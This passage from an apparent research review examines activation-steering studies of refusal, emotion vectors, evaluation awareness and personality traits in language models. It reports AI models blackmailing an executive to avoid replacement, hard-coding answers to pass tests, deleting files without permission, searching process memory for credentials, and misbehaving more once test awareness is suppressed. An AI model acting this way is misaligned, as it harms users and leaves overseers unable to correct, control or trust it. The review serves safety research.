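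Son and colleagues also split each direction into a part along a common direction, halfway between the two, and a part perpendicular to it. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the perpendicular part 0.32 to 0.39. This adds no new evidence, because both figures follow from the cosine. If two directions of length one have cosine c, then

length of the common part = √((1 + c)/2).

For c = 0.70 this gives 0.92. Even for perpendicular directions, which share nothing, it gives 0.71.

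Probes give better evidence. Son and colleagues trained one probe on the part of the activations common to both kinds of declining and another on the part specific to each kind, and compared each with a probe trained on shuffled labels. The probe on the common part beat its shuffled-label comparison by about 0.45 AUROC, while the probe on the specific part beat its own by only about 0.11. Most of the difference between declined prompts and their controls therefore seems to be common to both kinds.

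They also trained probes on one kind of declining and tested them on the other. Accuracy in the table is the share of prompts the probes correctly classified as declined or control, so guessing would give 0.50.

| Probe trained on | Accuracy on missing knowledge | Accuracy on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | 0.95–0.96 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Safety | 0.80–0.86 | 0.82–0.86 |

The safety probe did about as well on missing knowledge as on safety, while the knowledge probe did little better than guessing on safety. Transfer between probes need not be symmetric, even though cosine similarity is. Suppose that safety prompts differ from their controls by (1, 0) and knowledge prompts by (1, 0.9), which gives a cosine of 0.74. If the second number varies little from prompt to prompt, a probe trained on knowledge prompts will rely mostly on it and will fail on safety prompts, where that number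 is the same as in the controls. A probe trained on safety prompts has to use the first number, which separates both kinds of prompt from their controls.

Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusal depends more on the shared signal, while abstention depends more on judging whether the request is answerable. However, the second number might only reflect the probe detecting unfamiliar names, which could be enough to do very well on the knowledge prompts because they ask about fictional or non-existent things.

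### "Commit, then specify"

To explain these results, Son and colleagues suggest that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. The agreement between the two directions peaked between a quarter and halfway through the network and remained fairly high after that. The part specific to missing knowledge stayed near zero through most of the network, then rose for knowledge prompts and fell for safety prompts in the final layers.

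Son and colleagues then treated the directions as final activations and converted them into scores for words. The common direction favoured "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". In a steering test, adding either full direction generally made the models decline more of the control prompts. The effect was strong in the fine-tuned Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. Adding only the part specific to one kind of refusal could change the reason the model gave, though the researchers show this with examples rather than a count.

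The network represents differences between the two kinds of prompt long before the final layers, since the one-sided transfer between probes was already present in early layers. This information seems to start affecting the choice of words late in the network. The data don't show that the model decides to decline before it has any reason to, though the word "commit" may suggest this. Some of the late rise may also come from longer activations, since their length usually grows from layer to layer and the measure doesn't correct for it. Directions from other layers gave a similar pattern, so the rise was not specific to the final-layer direction used to measure it.

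The proposed order also lacks a direct causal test. One could block the shared signal in the middle layers and see whether the model still gives a reason for declining. If it did, the specific signal would not depend on a prior commitment.

### Why the measured overlap varies so much

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compares three reasons for declining to answer: unclear questions, missing knowledge, and conflict with human values (here, harmful requests). The prompts come in pairs that share a template and differ only in the part that gives a reason to decline. For example, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is unclear because more than one film has that title, while asking about "the 2006 film" makes it clear. A question about the author of an invented novel becomes answerable when the title is replaced with *Pride and Prejudice*.

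They computed each direction from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others, mainly in Qwen3 4B. Adding a direction in the middle layers made the model decline more unclear questions and more questions about invented things, but also more questions it should have answered. Subtracting it made the model decline less often on all three grounds. In one case, the unsteered model gave a confident but wrong date for a bill about the Pledge of Allegiance. With the direction for unclear questions added, the model asked which bill the user meant.

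Steering along the direction for refusing unclear questions also affected refusals for missing knowledge, but not refusals based on human values. Steering along either the missing-knowledge or the human-values direction affected all three kinds of refusal. For example, subtracting the human-values direction led the model to invent an actress for a film role that it had previously said it didn't recall.

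Directions from matched pairs of prompts had larger effects than directions from separately collected sets, whether the researchers added or subtracted them. This is probably because the separate sets also differed in topic and style. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the test prompts were built the same way as the matched pairs, which favoured the matched directions.

The effects were much the same whether or not the model reasoned in writing first. But *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that in another model, written reasoning partly restored the refusal that steering had weakened.

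Despite these cross-effects, the directions had little overlap. The directions for missing knowledge and human values had a cosine of 0.19, whereas Son and colleagues measured 0.70 to 0.79 for nearly the same pair of grounds for refusing. Other comparisons fall between these values or below them.

| Source | Comparison with safety refusal | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Missing knowledge | 0.70–0.79 |
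| Lim and colleagues | Several kinds of unanswerable question | 0.25–0.68 |
| Itai and colleagues | Missing knowledge | 0.19 |
| Itai and colleagues | Unclear questions | 0.09 |

The most likely explanation is that the studies chose their prompts differently. Son and colleagues used only prompts that the models actually declined, with controls that the models answered. Itai and colleagues chose prompts by what the model should do, and it often answered unclear questions anyway. Their directions therefore partly contrast two kinds of question rather than two kinds of behaviour. If the shared signal is tied to declining itself, it would be weak in a direction built from prompts that the model doesn't decline.

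*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) fits this explanation. It examines unanswerable mathematics and programming questions that models tend to answer anyway. At least 96% of the safety-refusal direction, measured by squared length, lay outside a space of ten directions that represent impossibility, and no direction in that space had a cosine with the refusal direction above about 0.18. Although this overlap was well above chance, it was small, so a model can represent a question as impossible without much of the signal that goes with refusing.

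Other differences probably contribute. Son and colleagues used the same topics and templates for both grounds, while Itai and colleagues used factual questions for one and instructions for the other. Son and colleagues report the layer with the highest cosine, whereas Itai and colleagues took each direction from the layer where it steered best, and those layers differed. To separate these explanations, researchers could sort one set of prompts by whether the model declined and compute the directions for each group at the same layer.

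Even abstention may not have a single direction. Lim and colleagues computed directions for questions with missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics problems and questions with false premises, and found cosines of only 0.24 to 0.57 between them. When they added the main component shared by all three to the activations, the models abstained on 78% to 100% of questions they had previously answered, compared with at most 13% for a random vector of the same size.

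The replies gave different reasons for refusing, as in the Cleopatra example in the first section. With the abstention direction, 87% to 96% of valid replies cited a lack of information, uncertainty or a false premise. With the refusal direction, 96% to 100% cited safety. But subtracting the abstention direction also weakened refusal of harmful requests, so the two behaviours are not independent. Aaliyan's *Two Refusals or One?* compared the two kinds of direction at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and ablated each in turn. According to Lim and colleagues, the results showed that safety refusal and abstention don't depend on the same dominant direction.

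### How the added vector takes effect

If different directions control refusal in the same way, they may act through the same parts of the network. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how a vector for safety refusal affects later layers in three models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters. They compared steered and unsteered runs on the same text to estimate how much each connection between parts of the network contributed to the change in the next token. In each model, 8% to 11% of the connections after the steered layer were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect, while the remaining connections reproduced almost none of it.

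Attention in a transformer computes scores that determine which earlier tokens to draw on, and values that it copies from those tokens. Cheng and colleagues froze each of these in turn at what it would have been without steering. Freezing the scores reduced the effect of steering by only 8.8% on average, while freezing the values reduced it by 64%. The vector therefore works mainly by changing the values. Blocking the vector's direct input to the MLP layers reduced the effect by 45%, so it doesn't work only through attention.

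An attention head transforms the added vector the same way for every prompt, apart from a change of scale. Cheng and colleagues could therefore calculate what each head adds because of steering and translate it into words. For several heads in Gemma 2 2B, the words included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "never". The method worked even for a vector whose direct translation looked meaningless. The words concern harm as well as refusal, which supports the suspicion that the refusal direction mixes the two.

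Cheng and colleagues also compared three vectors for refusal, one from difference in means and two from different kinds of training. The cosines between these vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the important connections overlapped by about 90%. The connections found for one vector also reproduced most of the effect of the others, while a random set twice as large reproduced less than a tenth. They could set 85% to 96% of each vector's numbers to zero and keep most of the effect, and the numbers that mattered overlapped between the vectors more than expected by chance.

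This is the clearest explanation so far of how different directions can have the same effect without having to represent the same thing. But all three vectors were built to control safety refusal and acted at the same layer. To test whether different kinds of declining share a control, researchers would need to trace a vector that controls declining when the model lacks knowledge or the question is unclear in the same way, and see whether it acts through the same connections.

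## Do emotion-like states, a sense of risk or a suspicion of being tested make a model more careful?

People often take more care when they are worried, when much is at stake or when someone is watching. Language models have internal signals for each of these. Steering along them changes what models do in risky situations, but it is hard to predict whether a model will become more or less careful. Steering towards calm made blackmail rarer in one Claude model, while steering towards peace and relaxation made destructive actions more common in a later one.

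Researchers define these states *functionally*, by what triggers them and how they affect behaviour. A model could therefore have a state that works like fear in every test described here and still experience nothing.

### How Anthropic built its emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The direction for an emotion is then

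average over the stories with that emotion − average over all the emotions.

They also removed from each direction the components along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text. Each direction compares one emotion with the others, not with neutral text, so subtracting the "calm" vector moves the activations away from calm and towards the average of all 171 emotions, rather than making the model emotionless.

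Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors respond to meaning and not just to emotional words by changing one number in a prompt. A user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 mg or a life-threatening 8,000 mg of Tylenol (paracetamol) and asks for help getting more. The two prompts gave no systematic difference in early layers, but in later layers the value along "terrified" was higher for the larger dose, including at the last token before the reply. The user is cheerful in both versions, so the user's mood alone can't explain the difference. In a similar test with a range of doses, "afraid" rose and "calm" fell as the dose became dangerous.

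These values mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text that the model is reading or about to write. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one a good reply would express. Values during the reply correlated more strongly with values just before it (0.87) than with values at the end of the user's message (0.59). The researchers found no emotional state of the assistant that stayed active throughout a conversation, though the model can still draw on earlier emotional content through attention.

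The vectors also affect which activities the model says it prefers. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players. They then steered the model while it read the names of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time against another would now be chosen 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

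The push was half the typical length of an activation, compared with at most 6% in the confidence experiment on Gemma. It was also applied to the words that named the activity, so it may have changed how pleasant the activity sounded rather than any state of the model's own.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares these findings with emotions in biological systems and finds only a partial match. Human emotions have variable neural signatures, whereas the vectors are consistent and discrete. Emotions in animals also reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, and the paper concludes that the representations in Claude change its output without doing this.

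### Desperation, calm and misconduct

In one of Anthropic's tests, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released model rarely does so. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that steering towards "desperate" raised this rate and steering towards "calm" lowered it. Steering away from "calm" produced especially extreme replies, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

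Adding the "desperate" vector also made the model cheat more on programming tasks, and adding the "calm" vector made it cheat less. Only a trick could pass all the tests in these tasks. In one example, the model had to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The value along "desperate" rose with each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only for the numbers in the tests, and fell once the shortcut passed.

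The wording of the replies did not reliably show what was driving them. When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model cheated more often, with capitalised outbursts and celebrations in its text. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's reasoning read as composed and methodical. A monitor that checked only for agitated text would have missed those cases.

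Not every unpleasant emotion made misconduct more likely. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, perhaps because it removed some hesitation. A moderate push towards "anger" also increased blackmail, but a strong push made the model expose the affair to the whole company, which lost it its leverage. A falling blackmail rate can therefore mean that the model is doing something worse.

*Gemotions*, a replication on the open model Gemma 4 31B with its weights compressed to four bits, used 171,000 stories. The vectors were arranged similarly to those in the original study. "Afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.974, and the main axis of variation ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions at all 11 layers examined. The blackmail scenario gave these results over 100 runs per setting.

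| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Away from "calm" | 91% |
| Towards "desperate" | 89% |
| None | 86% |
| Towards "calm" | 82% |

The four rates are in the expected order, but the differences are small. With 100 runs each, the standard error of the difference between two rates is about 5 percentage points. None of the steered rates clearly differs from the baseline, and even the 9-point gap between the highest and lowest rates falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

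The project's page acknowledges that the high baseline limits what the experiment could show. Steering could add at most 14 points. With Claude's baseline of 22%, the same shifts in log-odds would have produced rates from 17% to 32%. But the high baseline can't explain why "calm" had so little effect, since the rate had plenty of room to fall. The steering may have been too weak, or these vectors may matter less in Gemma. The experiment also had no run with random vectors for comparison.

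### When calm makes a model reckless

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report on a more capable model, describes an experiment in which pleasant emotions made the model less careful. The researchers collected transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in which the model had taken a destructive step without permission, such as deleting files the user hadn't mentioned or overwriting another developer's work. They cut each transcript just before that step and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue from there, with and without steering.

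Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" increased destructive actions. Steering towards frustration and paranoia reduced them, as did steering towards character traits such as "cautious", "analytical" and "perfectionist". Without steering, destructive steps also tended to follow higher values on the vectors for pleasant emotions and lower values on those for unpleasant ones. The researchers tested many vectors and singled out the groups with reliable effects, so these effect sizes may be somewhat inflated.

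Anthropic's explanation is that the vectors change how often the model stops to think. It wrote out its reasoning before acting less often with the pleasant emotions and more often with the unpleasant ones. This reasoning generally made destructive actions less likely, apparently by drawing attention to the risks. Anthropic compares this to people in a bad mood, who tend to ruminate and feel less able to act. The finding may also weaken the objection that Claude's emotion vectors change only its output, because a change in how long a model deliberates is at least similar to a change in how fast it decides.

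Steering towards calm reduced blackmail in one model but increased destructive actions in another. The two kinds of misconduct may have different causes, which is a more likely explanation than the difference in labels, since "calm", "peaceful" and "relaxed" fell into the same cluster in Gemma. Blackmail requires a plan, which the model reasons its way to under pressure, and desperation increases that pressure. Deleting someone's files requires only haste. A vector that relieves pressure and also shortens deliberation would then reduce blackmail but make destructive actions more likely. The result for "nervous" fits this account, since hesitation seems to have protected against misconduct in both models. But the models and tasks differed too, and nobody has run both tests on one model with the same vectors.

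### Registering a risk without acting on it

A model can represent an action as unsafe and still carry on with it. In one Claude Code session, a user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to submit a signed change to some code, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It searched the file system for them and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. Sparse-autoencoder features for security risks and data leaks were active during the search and grew stronger as the model's attempts escalated.

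Anthropic then had the model continue the same transcript while steering it with one of these features, which represents unsafe and risky code. Adding the feature made the model search for credentials less, because it more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Subtracting the feature also reduced the search, because the model tried ordinary methods and never considered looking in the program's memory.

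In some other settings, a moderate push towards a feature of this kind made the misconduct more likely, and only a stronger push made the model refuse. Anthropic suggests that such a feature represents both the forbidden act and a negative judgement of it, and that a weak push mainly activates the representation of the act, while a strong one triggers the judgement. Slightly increasing a model's sense of risk could therefore make it less cautious.

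In June 2026, Anthropic reported a similar combination in Claude Mythos 5. The model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and its activations indicated that it represented those actions as transgressive while taking them.

The effect of an emotion can also reverse as the emotion gets stronger. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model along valence, arousal and dominance, the three quantities that Subaharan's program wrote into the prompt. They found sparse-autoencoder features for each quantity by changing only the emotion assigned to the model while keeping the task the same. Performance did not consistently rise or fall as an emotion got stronger, and some emotional settings made the model safer.

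### Can an unseen state influence a later choice?

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, the fixed-text experiment mentioned in the first section, Berg and Kaiser ruled out the possibility that an emotion vector affects behaviour only by changing the text that the model then reads and continues. They built a valence vector from 448 short first-person passages, half showing pleasant states such as relief and half showing unpleasant ones such as dread.

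In each session, the model visited two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each and described them without any steering. The researchers then ran this transcript through the model again, adding the vector only on the turns about one of the zones. They switched steering off before asking the model which zone it would like to continue in. The measure of preference is

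choice margin = ln(probability of the steered zone) − ln(probability of the other zone).

A margin of 0 means no preference, and a margin of 0.69 means that the steered zone is twice as probable. Berg and Kaiser compared each margin with the margin for the same transcript without steering. Since the words are identical, any difference must come from the stored intermediate results.

In five of seven open models, pleasant steering made the model favour the steered zone and unpleasant steering made it favour the other one. The effect was not robust in Qwen3-32B or Gemma 3 27B. It reversed when the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, as expected if the vector represents something like good and bad. Random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects. In the five models, vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow also had smaller effects,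 which mostly did not depend as clearly on the vector's sign.

However, the stored state seems to record whether a place is good or bad for anyone, rather than how the model felt there. In three models, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the transcripts so that someone called Maya visited the zones. Steering during her visits moved the model's own choice 0.99 to 1.08 times as much as steering during its own visits. It also moved the model's prediction of what Sam would choose, even though Sam had never been to either zone. In the Claude experiment, steering may likewise have made the activities seem good or bad for anyone, as it also acted on the description of an option.

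Berg and Kaiser measured the effect in four versions of OLMo 2 32B, saved at successive stages of training. It was very small in the base version and reached nearly its full size after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The valence vector hardly changed, so this training seems to have connected an existing representation to the model's choices.

In a final experiment, OLMo had a tool that removed any steering in effect. The model was told only that an "adjustment" had been applied.

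| Steering in force | Share of turns on which the model removed it |
|---|---|
| Unpleasant, full strength | about 35% |
| Unpleasant, half strength | about 21% |
| Pleasant | 4–5% |
| Random direction | about 7% |

The model did not seek out pleasant steering in the same way. At full strength, it applied the pleasant adjustment to itself in 13.5% of conversations, not significantly more than the 10% when no steering had been imposed. In one conversation, it removed the unpleasant steering and wrote in the same turn that it had no personal experiences. This experiment did not keep the text fixed, so the model may have reacted to its own gloomy sentences. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the behaviour resembles what counts as evidence of valence in animals, but leaves open whether the model feels anything.

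### States that come from the wording of the prompt

Li and colleagues, whose study of six "functional metacognitive" states is described in the first section, also steered along the directions their probes had found. One of the states was perceived risk, so the study directly tests whether a sense of risk makes a model careful. They scored replies on features expected to accompany each state. The score for perceived risk counts phrases such as "please verify" and advice to consult a professional. The table shows the score when they added the direction minus the score when they subtracted it, so a positive number means that steering had the expected effect.

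| State | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 235B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.01 | −0.12 | +0.49 | −0.07 |
| Self-assessed capability | +0.29 | −0.14 | −0.44 | +0.07 |
| Evaluation awareness | −0.50 | −0.18 | 0.00 | +0.33 |
| Computational effort | −0.14 | +0.44 | +1.13 | −0.63 |
| Audience expertise | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| Task focus ("intentionality") | +0.02 | +0.13 | −0.31 | +0.79 |

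Perceived risk had a clear effect in the expected direction only in the largest model. That was also the only model whose wording became much more cautious when the prompt itself described the task as safety-critical. However, the score measures cautious language, which a model can produce without acting more carefully.

Li and colleagues emphasise a result about self-assessed capability. Steering this state from low to high in the 14-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 25% to 44%. But they used only 16 questions, so the number of right answers rose from 4 to 7. The unsteered model got 6 right, so steering it towards high self-assessed capability gained only one more. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the same steering lowered the number of right answers from 14 to 13 and increased hedging. Differences this small can easily arise by chance.

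Steering towards evaluation awareness had the opposite of the expected effect in two models. Li and colleagues assumed that a model that detects a test will write formally, as people do in exams. When they steered the 30-billion-parameter model towards this state, it used twice as many contractions as when they steered it away, and fewer headings. They suggest that the direction and the score simply have opposite signs. That doesn't fit well with the effect of the prompts, because telling the same model that its answer would be scored made its replies more formal.

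Steering along audience expertise barely changes the replies in four of the five models, including a very small Qwen model that the table omits. This matches the finding in the first section. In the largest model, however, steering changed the score by −0.50, which is one of the bigger shifts in the table and in the wrong direction.

Five of the six rows contain both increases and decreases, as one would expect if much of the variation were noise. The steering was probably also weak, because Li and colleagues added a vector of length one regardless of the length of the activations.

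The near-perfect probe scores for the largest model also need some caution, because its accuracy at every layer is a multiple of one seventh. This suggests that the probe was tested on about seven examples, not the 80 that the described procedure would leave. The figures for the 30-billion-parameter model don't have this problem. But all six states came from framing sentences, such as "You are a small model that often makes mistakes", so even a perfect probe doesn't show that a model assesses its own ability or the danger of a task when no one has described them.

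### Suppressing the suspicion of being tested

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, it will seem more careful in tests than it is in ordinary use. Developers can look for signs of suspicion in what the model writes, but it may suspect a test without showing it in writing. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic therefore also used a natural language autoencoder to read the activation just before each reply.

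The tests were audits that used simulated users and situations to try to elicit misconduct. After removing scenarios that mentioned testing, Anthropic found signs that the model suspected a test on 7.6% of its turns, and unclear signs on another 9.4%. The model mostly didn't voice its suspicion. In ordinary Claude Code sessions within the company, Anthropic found signs of suspicion on 7 of about 2,700 turns. Suspicion was most common in scenarios where the model faced being shut down, acted with great autonomy when the stakes were high, or came across wrongdoing. The model didn't behave noticeably better or worse in those scenarios than in others, but they also differ from the others in many ways besides suspicion.

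Steering provides a more direct test. Anthropic computed a vector for test awareness from pairs of prompts that differed in whether an agent recognises that it is being tested. It made a second vector for being monitored and a third for behaving differently when observed. It then subtracted one vector at a time at every layer during the audits. The steering strength was 0.1 times the typical activation length in the middle layer, which was about the highest strength that didn't make the model produce odd text. As controls, Anthropic used vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

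Subtracting any of the three vectors made an early version of Mythos Preview less likely to mention being tested and made it misbehave moderately more. The largest increase was in helping users with harmful requests, with smaller increases in obeying harmful operator instructions and deceiving users. The rise in deception came from slightly higher ratings across many conversations rather than a few serious lies, since no conversation scored above 4 out of 10. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without steering.

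The model may have helped with more harmful requests for either of two reasons. It may have refused partly because it suspected a test, in which case it would be less careful with real users. Or the vector may represent a more general wariness. A request for help buying enriched uranium looks suspicious both as a test and as a request, and subtracting one kind of suspicion could weaken the other. The train sentences don't control for this, because they have nothing to do with suspicion. A vector for distrusting other people would be a better comparison.

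Anthropic has run versions of this test on several models. The table of contents of its earlier card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists the test, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 extends it to tests of deception, sycophancy and knowledge of biology. Anthropic says the modest increases in Mythos Preview are in line with those in previous models.

*I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* quotes a passage saying that suppressing evaluation awareness increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in recent earlier models. The passage comes from a review that Mythos Preview wrote of Anthropic's draft at the company's request. The review lists this finding among the concerns that received the most attention inside the company.

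A larger increase may not mean that Opus 4.7 depends more on suspicion to stay honest. Subtracting a vector at the same relative strength may remove more suspicion from one model than from another, or damage one of them more. The early version of Mythos Preview also faced a slightly different set of scenarios from the final one, so results can differ even within a single card. To compare two models fairly, Anthropic would have to use the same scenarios for both and choose strengths that reduce their awareness of being tested by the same amount.

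## Does steering openness or another trait change what a model does, or only what it says of itself?

Steering along a personality trait usually changes how a model describes itself, but it changes what the model does much less reliably. In the most thorough comparison so far, vectors built from descriptions of risk-loving people changed models' answers to questionnaires but not the risks they took in two games. Vectors built from the models' own choices in those games changed the risks they took but not their questionnaire answers.

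### Steering the Big Five

Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits, the *Big Five*: extraversion (being outgoing), agreeableness (being kind and cooperative), conscientiousness (being organised and reliable), neuroticism (being anxious and easily upset) and openness to experience. People rate how well statements describe them. Agreeing with "I have a vivid imagination" raises the openness score, and agreeing with "I am not interested in abstract ideas" lowers it. Neither statement concerns willingness to answer questions or disclose information.

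Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for the five traits in Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model fill in a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explain every answer. They used the answers to score each character on the five traits, and the explanations as a description of the character. The model then answered ten ordinary questions in keeping with each description, and they used linear regression to find the direction in the activations that best predicted the scores for each trait.

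These directions worked well as probes, cleanly separating adjectives that go with a trait from those that go with its opposite, especially in the middle and late layers. But the scores came from Llama's own ratings of the characters, so the probes show how Llama represents personality and don't establish that it has one.

Frising and Balcells gave the steered model ten statements, five extraverted and five introverted, and asked it to choose the five that fitted it best. With the most reliable vector, its choices moved steadily from introverted to extraverted as the steering strength increased. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no effect, and the model chose extraverted statements at every strength. Frising and Balcells saw little change in open-ended answers. They used the statement test only for extraversion, so it can't show how well openness to experience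 responds to steering.

The weak effect on free text may come from the steering method, which added the vector only at the last token of the prompt. The vector could therefore influence the reply only through what the model had stored for that token. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) instead added a vector to every token of the reply. The vector was built from 500 first-person statements that express a trait and 500 that express its opposite, and its strength was increased until the text stopped being fluent. The test questions described a situation, such as children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog, and asked the model what it would do. In 11 of 14 models, steering changed the answers more than a strong personality prompt did, by 3.6% to 16.4% on a combined score for all five traits. Steering only every second token had a weaker effect, which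 fits this explanation.

The vectors did not isolate one trait, though. When Blas and colleagues increased one, the others tended to rise or fall too. They also did not test whether the model would act on the intention it states in an answer that begins "I would".

A vector can also fail to affect the trait it targets. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, tested an 8-billion-parameter model on requests for advice that required it to reason and then pick an option. The table shows how often it picked an option typical of high openness to experience. Without intervention, it did so 52.1% of the time.

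| Method | Towards openness to experience | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Personality prompt | 61.6% | 40.3% |
| Difference-in-means vector | 61.4% | 35.2% |
| One sparse-autoencoder feature | 54.4% | 51.6% |

The feature barely worked for this trait, although the corresponding feature for extraversion raised the score from 44.6% to 66.1% in one direction and lowered it to 39.7% in the other. One likely reason is the lenient selection rule, which accepted any feature if steering with it visibly changed the trait in the answers to a single test question. The difference-in-means vector worked well for this trait, but for extraversion it lowered the score whichever way Zhang and colleagues steered, and for neuroticism it left at most 28% of the replies usable.

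### Openness to experience and test scores

Steering this trait can also change how many questions a model gets right. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, tested this with six benchmarks for reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. To raise a trait, they boosted the neurons that are active more often on text showing the trait and suppressed those active more often on text showing its opposite. To lower the trait, they did the reverse. The table compares accuracy in the two settings, in percentage points.

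| Trait | Average size of the gap | Raised minus lowered | Cases in the usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience | 12.0 | +11.2 | 90.5% |
| Extraversion | 11.7 | +10.4 | 90.5% |
| Agreeableness | 8.1 | +6.5 | 73.8% |
| Conscientiousness | 6.3 | +5.8 | 88.1% |
| Neuroticism | 4.0 | −1.9 | 57.1% |

Openness to experience had the largest effect, almost always in the same direction across models and benchmarks. Chen and colleagues compare this with the link between openness and intelligence in people. But all ten settings, whichever trait they changed and in whichever direction, lowered accuracy on one set of reasoning problems and raised it on the instruction-following test. Much of the change therefore seems to come from disturbing the network at all. Lowering openness may just do more damage than raising it, so the gap between the two doesn't show that raising openness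 makes a model better. Changing the same number of random neurons by the same amount would test this. In a family of Qwen models, the effects on reasoning also shrank almost to noise at 14 billion parameters.

This verdict is compatible with the one from Frising and Balcells, because a model can lose accuracy without sounding any less imaginative. Frising and Balcells changed a 70-billion-parameter model's activations at one token and tested whether it would express a trait. Chen and colleagues tested whether smaller models would get more answers right when neurons were changed throughout the computation. Neither study measured refusals, abstentions or hedging, so neither shows that raising openness to experience makes a model more open in these respects.

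### Saying and doing in two games of risk

To compare words with actions, researchers need to measure both under the same intervention. An earlier study, *The Personality Illusion* (2025), did this with prompts. People high in self-regulation usually take fewer risks, but when the study gave models a persona high in this trait, they rated themselves as more self-regulated and took as many risks as before in a card game. However, the questionnaire and the game were different prompts, so the persona might have put the models in a different internal state in each.

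In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore used steering, which adds the same vector in both settings. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families.

In the first game, the Columbia Card Task, 32 cards lie face down. Most of them win points, but a known number are loss cards, and turning one over brings a large penalty and ends the round. The model has to say in advance how many cards it would turn over. In the second game, each pump of a balloon earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the money is lost. Here the model says how many times it would pump. The researchers didn't sample an answer. They read the probability of every possible number and calculated

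risk score = ln(probability of more than half the maximum) − ln(probability of half or less).

One of the two questionnaires, the BFI-44, measures the Big Five without mentioning risk. The researchers combined its five scores using the profile typical of people who take risks, high on extraversion and openness and low on the other three traits. The second questionnaire, DOSPERT, asks how likely the respondent is to do 30 risky things, such as gambling. The researchers scored both questionnaires much as they scored the games, using the probabilities of high and low ratings.

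The researchers added each vector once and subtracted it once, and the *swing* is the difference between the two scores. If adding a vector makes the model 50% likely to turn over more than 16 cards, and subtracting it makes this 10% likely, the scores are 0 and −2.20, so the swing is 2.20. They measured swings in units of the standard deviation of the swings from random vectors. If that standard deviation were 0.2, a swing of 2.20 would be 11 units. They counted a vector as effective if its swing was more than 3.5 units above the random average in the intended direction.

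They built vectors in nine ways, which fall into four families. The table shows the median swings in these units.

| Source of the vector | Example | Games | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game (2 methods) | "Take maximum risks" | 6.2 | 6.9 on the BFI-44, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| The model's own choices (2 methods) | Rounds where it would turn over many cards, compared with few | 42.1 | 1.8 |
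| Descriptions of risk-takers (3 methods) | "seeks thrills and adventure" | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles (2 methods) | "outgoing, energetic, sociable" | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from the five methods based on descriptions of a person were effective in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but in none of the 40 corresponding combinations with a game. Vectors from the model's own choices were effective in all 16 of their combinations with a game, but their typical effect on the questionnaires was no larger than chance could explain. Instructions for the game worked in 11 of 16 combinations with a game and 24 of 32 with a questionnaire.

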